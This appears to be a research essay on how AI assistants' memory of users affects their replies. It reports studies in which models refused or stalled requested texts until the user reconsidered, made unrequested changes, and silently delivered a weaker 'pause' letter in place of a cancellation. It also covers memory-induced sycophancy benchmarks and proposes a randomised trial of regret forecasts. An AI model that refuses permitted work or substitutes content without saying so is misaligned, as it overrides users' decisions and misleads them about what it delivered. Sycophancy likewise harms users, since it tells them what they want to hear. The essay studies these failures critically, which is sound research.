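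Six models produced the requested text in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 always did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in only 4 of 45, usually because it required the executive to explain or reconsider first. When five of the models received the same requests without the earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130, so the earlier conversation caused the resistance.

Signs of doubt made some models more resistant. Kimi K2.6 wrote the offer to Alex in 8 of 15 runs when the executive had been consistent, but in 4 of 15 when the executive had wavered. People often waver while they are changing, so they may meet more resistance than people who have never questioned themselves.

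Models also made changes that the executive hadn't requested in 71 of the 197 texts they delivered, many of them apologies or conciliatory phrases. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out that decision. Another 36 contained an email that merely paused or delayed the plan to go public.

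Yang then tested what people do with such a text. In an invented scenario, 360 participants wrote a letter supporting a startup, later decided to withdraw their investment, and asked an assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, for a cancellation letter. When the assistant supplied the right letter, 88% of participants sent it. When it supplied a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, 75% sent that one. Of those 45 people, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. On average, participants given the wrong letter felt no more pressure to change their minds than those given the right one.

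Many participants may not have felt strongly about withdrawing. Even among those who received the right letter, 43% said afterwards that they would rather suspend the investment. Participants also had no real money at stake and couldn't edit the letter. The history in these experiments came from a single conversation or scenario, so it remains untested whether memories from months earlier have the same effect.

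Users may also come to accept the assistant's picture of them. Blashki (2026), a doctor in Melbourne, describes in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* how ChatGPT presented him with the main themes of his year. He was troubled that he had accepted them without question. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that Leah, reading that she "avoids conflict", might also accept the description without question.

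### PersistBench and memory-induced sycophancy

A model can also hold users to their past selves through memory-induced sycophancy, which is unwarranted agreement with a user caused by beliefs or traits held in memory. For example, Leah's record suggests that she avoids disagreements, a habit she is trying to break. If she asks how teams should handle disagreements, a sycophantic model would recommend avoiding them because of that record.

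Pulipaka and colleagues built PersistBench to measure this problem and a related one, the irrelevant use of memories from one topic in answers about another. Each of its 500 samples pairs a question with 4 to 16 invented memories, and human reviewers checked every sample. Each problem has 200 samples, and in the other 100, using a memory would improve the answer.

In one sycophancy sample, the user is a famous interior designer who believes that nobody should sacrifice beauty for practicality. The user asks about a junior designer's proposal to put stain-resistant fabric on a busy family's sofa. The models tended to dismiss the proposal and praise the user. In a sample about irrelevant memories, a user asks for help inventing a punk musician, and models added details from the user's corporate career to the character.

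The researchers tested 18 models. They generated three replies to each question in the first two groups and counted a failure if a judge model found the problem in any of them. The table shows the medians and the results for five of the models.

| Model | Irrelevant use of memories | Memory-induced sycophancy | Failure to use a helpful memory fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 18 models | 53.0% | 97.8% | 16.5% |
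| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.5% | 82.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |

Sycophancy was worst in samples where the model had an opening to validate the user's identity, with an average failure rate of 94.9%. The rate was 92.4% where the memories contained a stated belief and 92.0% where they contained a claim of expertise. The differences are small, but the result is discouraging for Leah, whose record contains a description of who she is.

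These failure rates don't measure everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program that kept modifying memories and questions to provoke failures, then kept the samples that also caused failures in other models. They argue that the sycophancy samples approximate the risk in real use, but most conversations don't combine a strong, mistaken belief with a question whose answer it could influence. The figures are also higher because they count the worst of three replies. For a single reply, the medians were about 28% for irrelevant memories and 87% for sycophancy.

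Memory clearly contributed, however. When five models answered the same sycophancy questions without memories, their average failure rate was about 30%. Even that may be too high, because the judge could still see the memories and may have mistaken coincidental agreement for sycophancy.

### Agreement in real histories

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students bring their ordinary questions to a chatbot for two weeks, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models these histories, or memory profiles made from them, and asked the models for advice about ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, so the study counted a reply as sycophantic if it found no fault with that person.

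| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

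Memory profiles increased agreement in three of the five models, usually by much more than the full conversations did. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the difference. Unrelated, machine-written conversations also made three models more agreeable, so some of the effect did not depend on the user. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change, which suggests that the problem is avoidable.

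Agreement with the user can also affect a reply's tone much more than its advice. In *User memory teaches health consumer AI to wrap a no in agreement*, Omar tested six models on 36 cases of misinformation about supplements. When a memory file showed that the patient favoured the supplement, the share of replies with agreeable language rose from 21.5% to 40.2%. The share that directly endorsed or permitted the supplement rose only from 4.9% to 6.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The share that cited evidence fell from 42.1% to 36.1%. An assistant might similarly tell Leah that her message was fine, but in such a soothing tone that she still felt she had done something wrong.

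### Why should an earlier self bind a later one?

A user's past statement can be evidence of what she wants now, though that evidence weakens if she has changed. It can also be a commitment, which some philosophers think still binds her even after she stops wanting to honour it.

Much of this debate concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems to enjoy every day. He imagines that years earlier she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and argues that her doctors should respect it. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as the pleasure of listening to music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy music but can no longer judge her life as a whole, so he would follow her earlier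 judgment.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life as it comes and care little about whether it forms a coherent whole. Someone who signs such a document may also misjudge what dementia would be like, and won't be able to revise her decision once she finds out. Dresser would protect the interests of the woman who is alive now and apparently content.

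Neither view gives Leah's record authority over her. For Dworkin, Margo's document remains in force because she has made no later decision while competent. Leah is competent, so she can cancel an earlier decision by making a new one, and so can Dana, who is still competent when she is furious.

Dworkin also considers a temporary loss of competence. A Jehovah's Witness has refused blood transfusions in writing, but begs for one while deranged. If he would recover and be appalled to have received it, Dworkin thinks giving it would violate his autonomy. Refusing him the transfusion resembles deferring to a calm-state preference, but Dworkin's conclusion depends on the man's derangement, which goes well beyond ordinary anger.

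Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) questions whether past desires matter at all once they are gone. Parfit imagines someone who, when young, wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later lost the desire. He has now lost it, and few people would say he has a reason to write poems for his younger self's sake.

Another of Parfit's cases supports the opposite conclusion. A young Russian nobleman plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He signs a document committing him to this, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe that the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

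The older nobleman is competent, so competence alone doesn't settle every case. But his wife faces a dilemma because his younger self asked her to make a promise, whereas Leah never asked her assistant to keep her timid.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences, such as having a child, that people can't fully imagine beforehand and that change what they value. If becoming assertive changes Leah in this way, her earlier self can't judge the result well, and her later self may approve only because the change gave her new values. So a forecast of whether she will be glad can't show whether she should change.

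### The end-of-history illusion

People also underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In one study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see today the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

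Memories of past change can be wrong, and the study covered decades, whereas Dana's plan to stay until spring covers months. Still, the study is a reason to be careful with statements that include "always" or "never", even when the user made them while calm. Someone who sets a permanent rule for her assistant is probably underestimating how soon she will want a different one.

### Users who want to be held to their plans

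An assistant with no memory would avoid the loop, but it would go along with whatever the user wanted at that moment. If someone who is trying to stop drinking asked for help choosing a whisky, the assistant wouldn't know they were trying to stop. Having no memory wouldn't make the assistant neutral, either. Even without any history, the models that Jain and colleagues tested found no fault with the user in 30% to 73% of replies.

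Forgetting could even favour the old self, because people easily fall back on old habits and lose sight of new intentions on a bad day. Suppose Leah told her assistant in September that she wanted to stop apologising, then lost her nerve one evening in October and asked it to write a grovelling apology for having refused the shift. An assistant that remembered only her habits would write it, but one that remembered her plan could ask whether she had anything to apologise for.

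Some people welcome being held to what they said earlier. Yang found an online post by a programmer who had told an assistant not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn a project's architecture himself. When he later asked for complete code, the assistant declined and reminded him of the rule, and he was delighted. Unlike Leah, he had asked for the constraint. Such consent justifies much firmer reminders than a trait the assistant has inferred does.

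### Which remedies would help?

One remedy is to show the model fewer memories, but this can also hide helpful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models only memories that closely resembled the question. With the strictest filter, sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Such a filter might remove "avoids conflict", but it would probably also remove Leah's wish to stop apologising.

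Expiry dates work well for plans with a natural end, like Dana's, but one would help Leah less if each softened email renewed the old description of her. The period should therefore run from the last time she described herself that way, and the assistant's inferences shouldn't extend it. Even then, a plan could expire while she still wanted help keeping it.

Periodic review keeps the record from holding a user to her past self, but the question needs careful wording. If the assistant asks whether "avoids conflict" is still accurate, a user who is trying to change may agree because it has been true for most of her life. Asking "How would you like to handle disagreements now?" would let her describe what she is trying to become. Reviewing every entry would be tedious, so the assistant could review only those that affect how it treats her requests.

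Leah should also be able to disown an entry without giving a reason. The assistant could keep the entry as history, as it would a stale one, but stop relying on it or on any conclusions drawn from it, including the conclusion that the softened drafts showed regret. She can disown only the entries she can see.

Following the user's latest calm statement comes closest to what Dworkin and Dresser would allow a competent person. It also works for people who want to be held to a plan, because the plan stands until they calmly decide to drop it. The nobleman would lose his protection against his older self, but an ordinary user is safer with an assistant she can overrule.

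Deciding what counts as calm is difficult. If the assistant mistakes Leah's firmness for temper, it will also dismiss her when she writes, "I meant what I said." The rule would then keep the old description indefinitely. For a low-stakes message like hers, the assistant should accept her word that she is calm. Only something as serious as Dana's resignation would justify asking again later.

Some calm statements also deserve more weight than others. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their choices. They chose the same reply 74% of the time if they had originally found it much better, and 59% of the time if they had found it slightly better. A passing comment therefore shouldn't erase a plan that Leah has stated firmly, but a clear decision should.

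Asking her to confirm a change has a downside too. In one version of Yang's experiment, the assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view before it wrote the cancellation letter. Of these participants, 61% sent the letter, compared with 88% of those who received it straight away. If the assistant asked Leah "Are you sure?" every time she said no to someone, it could teach her to doubt herself again. It should send her message about Saturday as she wrote it.

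## Checking the forecasts against what users later say

Suppose the assistant estimated a 54% chance that Dana would disown her resignation email. To find out whether such estimates are accurate, someone has to ask Dana and many other users what they think once they are calm.

### Why the true answer is hard to observe

What the assistant did may affect what Dana says later, in a way that makes either choice look good. If the assistant held the email overnight, she may approve of the delay only because she still has her job and nothing bad has happened. If it sent the email, she may convince herself that resigning was right to avoid admitting a serious mistake.

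Researchers can't see what a user would have said if the assistant had acted differently, but they can compare groups. Suppose 200 users make similar angry requests to send an email, and researchers randomly choose 100 of the emails to send and 100 to hold. Two days later, 35 users in the first group say they regret their emails, while 65 in the second no longer want to send theirs. The groups were alike at the start, so the assistant's action probably caused most of the difference. A company that always sent the emails would conclude that 35% of angry requests were mistakes, and one that always held them would conclude 65%.

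The held emails probably give better evidence, because those users still have a real choice to make. Someone who has already resigned can only say what she wishes she had done, and Kang and Camerer's bidders chose differently when their choices counted. But holding an email can also change what someone wants, and by morning Dana may simply have lost her nerve.

Dana's answer may also depend on when researchers ask. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people regret actions more in the short term and inaction more in the long run. Dana might panic about money two days after resigning, but if she decided to stay, she might wish three months later that she had left. An early survey on its own would therefore make delays look better than they are.

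Answers are also noisy. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was 73% accurate, and people repeated their own strong preferences only 74% of the time, but a model could still do somewhat better. If people give their usual answer 85% of the time, two of their answers will agree only about three-quarters of the time, while a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 85% of the time. Asking some users twice would help researchers estimate how much forecasts could still improve.

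### Ratings given at the time

Many assistants already let users rate a reply with a thumbs up or down. These ratings are easy to collect, but Dana would probably give a thumbs up to an assistant that sent her email immediately.

The best evidence on this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a loose standard with only four levels.

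Severe cases were rare, ranging from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. But some closely resembled Dana's situation. Users sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received more thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

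This suggests that immediate ratings can reward replies people later regret, but the high and low ratings come from different conversations, so it doesn't show the same people changing their minds. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by finding expressions of regret. They could see regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. Someone who resigned with an assistant's help and regretted it a month later would probably tell a friend instead.

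Training on such ratings might not fix the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, on 360 invented prompts. When they picked the reply the model scored highest out of as many as 32, the share of harmful replies stayed the same or rose slightly. They suggest that assistants that remember a user's values might do less harm, but they didn't test this.

### Time spent and later regret on social media

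Kleinberg and colleagues' example of two video viewers shows that time spent on a platform doesn't reveal whether someone is glad they stayed. Ahmed and colleagues describe a study of 86,402 app sessions in which the length of a session predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic it felt, but whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit did matter. Another study they cite analysed more than 34,000 screenshots and found that people felt the most regret when they strayed from what they had meant to do.

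In one study, 21 people rated 1,445 social media sessions over a week. The gap between the time people meant to spend and the time they spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. People also regretted sessions more at night.

Ahmed and colleagues then tried to predict regret before a session began. Given one session that a person regretted more than their own average and one that they didn't, a model using phone data would rank the pair correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding smartwatch data raised this only to 74%. But the predictions reached 70% for only 5 of the 19 people they could assess individually. Forecasts can therefore work poorly for most users even when the average result looks respectable.

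No published study appears to have directly tested forecasts of calm-state preferences. A search of the preprint server arXiv found none, though it could have missed a study published elsewhere. Ahmed and colleagues came closest, but they studied scrolling, used no conversation history, and asked about regret soon after each session.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the best test of how memory affects regret. The researchers randomly assigned 992 people to discuss their relationships for five days with an assistant that remembered earlier sessions, one that had their survey answers, or one that had neither. The groups didn't differ in how much they regretted what they had shared or decided. But the researchers measured regret at the end of the fifth day, before many decisions could have gone wrong, and the study included no forecasts.

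### Why one user can't validate the system

Suppose Dana's assistant makes forecasts about six angry requests and gets five right. She might reasonably be impressed. But a forecaster that is right only 60% of the time will get at least five out of six right with probability

$$6 \times 0.6^5 \times 0.4 + 0.6^6 \approx 0.23$$

If people later say they regret 60% of their angry requests, an assistant could reach 60% accuracy by predicting regret every time, without knowing anything about the user. If 1,000 people each checked six of these predictions, about 233 would find at least five correct, and some of them would probably believe the assistant knew them well.

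A much better forecaster, right 85% of the time, would have a 78% chance of getting at least five of the six right. Dana's result is therefore only about three times as likely with the good forecaster as with the poor one. At two such requests a year, she would also need three years to collect six cases, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

### A trial of three forecasters

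A company could run a better test with many users who agree to take part:

1. On a calm day, each user consents to the trial and chooses which kinds of request it covers, such as emails and large purchases.
2. When the user makes one of these requests while upset, the system records three forecasts that nobody can change afterwards.
3. The system randomly chooses whether to send the email, ask one neutral question, or hold the email until morning. The user can always override a delay.
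4. After two days, a researcher checks that the user is calm and asks about the request.
5. After three months, the researcher asks again.

The forecasts differ only in what they use.

| Forecaster | Evidence |
|---|---|
| General prior | The situation, and what other participants later said about similar requests |
| Prior plus direct precedents | The same, plus this user's calm verdicts on nearly identical requests |
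| Prior plus full record | The same, plus everything else the assistant holds about the user |

Without the first forecaster, nobody could tell whether the record had added anything. Ahn and colleagues found 52 published studies that applied models' simulations of people. Only six compared the predictions with each person's own answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have predicted them. Researchers should also try a simple statistical model as the third forecaster, because in the kidney-allocation study, small models fitted to each person used past choices better than language models did.

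The record should affect the forecasts but not what the assistant says. In a UK AI Security Institute trial with 2,302 people, giving the assistant personal information raised the share who later reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). If the record made the neutral question more persuasive, more users would hold back, and forecasts of regret might look more accurate than they were.

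The trial also showed why later reports need a comparison group. Of the people who had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% reported following the assistant's advice.

The follow-up question should be the same for everyone: "Leaving aside anything you've learned since, would you want that email to have gone out that night, as you wrote it?" People can't ignore later events completely, so researchers should record what has happened since. They should also include some requests users made while calm, because people regret those too. If users regretted angry and calm requests equally often, anger would be a poor reason to pause.

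Outside researchers would need a company's help to randomly assign replies in its commercial assistant. Anthropic has piloted a programme in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies on Claude usage data. A randomised trial of the forecasts would go further, because it would have to link each forecast to the same person's later answers.

### Scoring the forecasts

Researchers should first check calibration, but a forecaster can pass that test by applying the general prior to everyone. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the user disowned the request and 0 if not, and a lower score is better.

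Suppose users disown 60 out of 100 requests. One forecaster gives every request a 60% chance of being disowned. The other gives 50 requests an 80% chance, and users disown 40 of them. It gives the remaining 50 a 40% chance, and users disown 20 of them. The table also shows the total harm each forecaster would cause in the two situations described earlier, in the same units.

| Measure | Always 60% | 80% or 40% |
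|---|---|---|
| Calibrated? | Yes | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Harm when a resignation is final (pause above 10%) | 40 | 40 |
| Harm when it can be withdrawn and delay is costly (pause above 56.5%) | 52 | 33 |

The second forecaster has the better Brier score, but it improves decisions only in the second situation. In the first situation, both would pause every request.

Random assignment also lets researchers compare decisions without guessing how much harm each would cause. Suppose the general prior and the full record recommend different actions for 300 out of 3,000 requests. Random assignment will have given about 100 of those users the action the full record recommended, and about 100 the action the prior recommended. If 60 of the first 100 approve of how the assistant handled their request, and 45 of the second, using the record raises approval by 15 percentage points where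 the two disagree, but by only 1.5 points across all requests. Even with 3,000 requests, a gap this large would arise by luck about 3% of the time if the two actions were equally good.

Users may approve of a delay because nothing happened, so judging forecasters by approval alone could favour whichever one recommends more delays. Researchers should therefore also count concrete results, such as missed deadlines and resignations that users tried to withdraw.

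### Users who don't answer

Some users will ignore the follow-up, and more will if it comes later. Luettgau and colleagues heard from about 95% of participants after two to three weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 86% of those who finished the main trial answered another survey four weeks later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) contacted 1,182 Character.AI users again after about a year, and 37% responded.

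These losses matter because regret may affect who answers. Someone who lost her job over an email may want nothing more to do with the assistant that sent it. Suppose 700 out of 1,000 users respond, and 30% of those respondents disown their requests. The true rate among all 1,000 users could be anywhere from 21% to 51%, depending on how many of the 300 who didn't respond also disown theirs.

Statistical corrections can narrow that range, but they depend on assumptions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which reports a three-week trial, assumed that the available data could account for any differences between people who dropped out and people who stayed. That assumption would fail here if users stayed silent because of a regret nobody had recorded. *Living with AI Companions* used a correction that also estimates who is likely to return,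 but that estimate can also be wrong.

For held emails, the system can record whether the user eventually sent the draft, even if she never answers a survey. Researchers should count users in the group they were assigned to, even if they override the delay. Otherwise, the delay group would lose its most determined users, and delays would look more welcome than they are.

### Uneven errors between groups

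Forecasts can be accurate overall and still lead to bad treatment of one group. Suppose a forecaster gives every angry request a 60% chance of regret. Native English speakers make 80% of the requests and later say they regret 65% of them. People writing in a second language make the other 20% and say they regret 40% of theirs. The overall rate is 60%, so the forecasts look calibrated. But if the assistant delays every request with a forecast above 56.5%, it will delay them all, and most of the second group's delays will be unnecessary.

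This could easily happen if a model mistook plain or blunt English for anger. The digital twins in the Columbia mega-study were also more accurate for some groups than for others. Researchers should report calibration and unnecessary delays for each group, and recruit extra people from small groups. If a group made 60 of the 3,000 requests, the assistant would hold about 20 of that group's emails, too few to support firm conclusions.

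The choice of participants can also hide failures. Akbulut and colleagues excluded 82 people, including some who left many questions blank, partly so that the assistant would have enough information to personalise its replies. Excluding people with short records from this trial would make the full record look more useful than it would be for new users.

### Experimenting on people in distress

Sending an email is what the user asked for, even if a forecaster expects them to regret it, and nobody yet knows whether the forecasts are good enough to justify doing anything else. Holding the email is arguably more intrusive than sending it, so users need to be able to override a hold.

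Some requests should be excluded from the experiment. If Ruth joined the trial on a quiet day and later asked for help leaving her husband, a random delay could put her in danger. Any sign of violence or self-harm should immediately end the random assignment and lead to an ordinary safety response. The trial would therefore produce no evidence about the most serious requests. Luettgau and colleagues accepted a similar limit by studying single conversations in the general population rather than people in crisis.

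They also screened every reply with an automatic filter. Without it, an estimated 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. A small pilot can catch other problems. In Akbulut and colleagues' pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers changed its instructions before the main study.

Users have to consent before they are in distress, and consent separately to the follow-up, since it asks them to revisit a bad night. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up an earlier experiment after one year. The researchers contacted only people who had agreed to hear from them again, then asked separately for permission to run the new survey and to link its answers to the old ones. Akbulut and colleagues told participants afterwards which group they had been in and offered to delete their data.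 Dana should also be able to have her answers deleted, even if that makes the results less complete.

People who volunteer to let an assistant hold their emails are probably more worried about acting on impulse than most. They may also regret more of their angry requests, so a company shouldn't assume that the same delays suit other users.

The company could start with a safer stage in which the assistant does what users ask while the system records forecasts and researchers follow up with users later. This stage would show only what people say after their emails have gone out. But if forecasts based on the full record were no more accurate than the general prior even then, there would be little reason to start randomly delaying emails.
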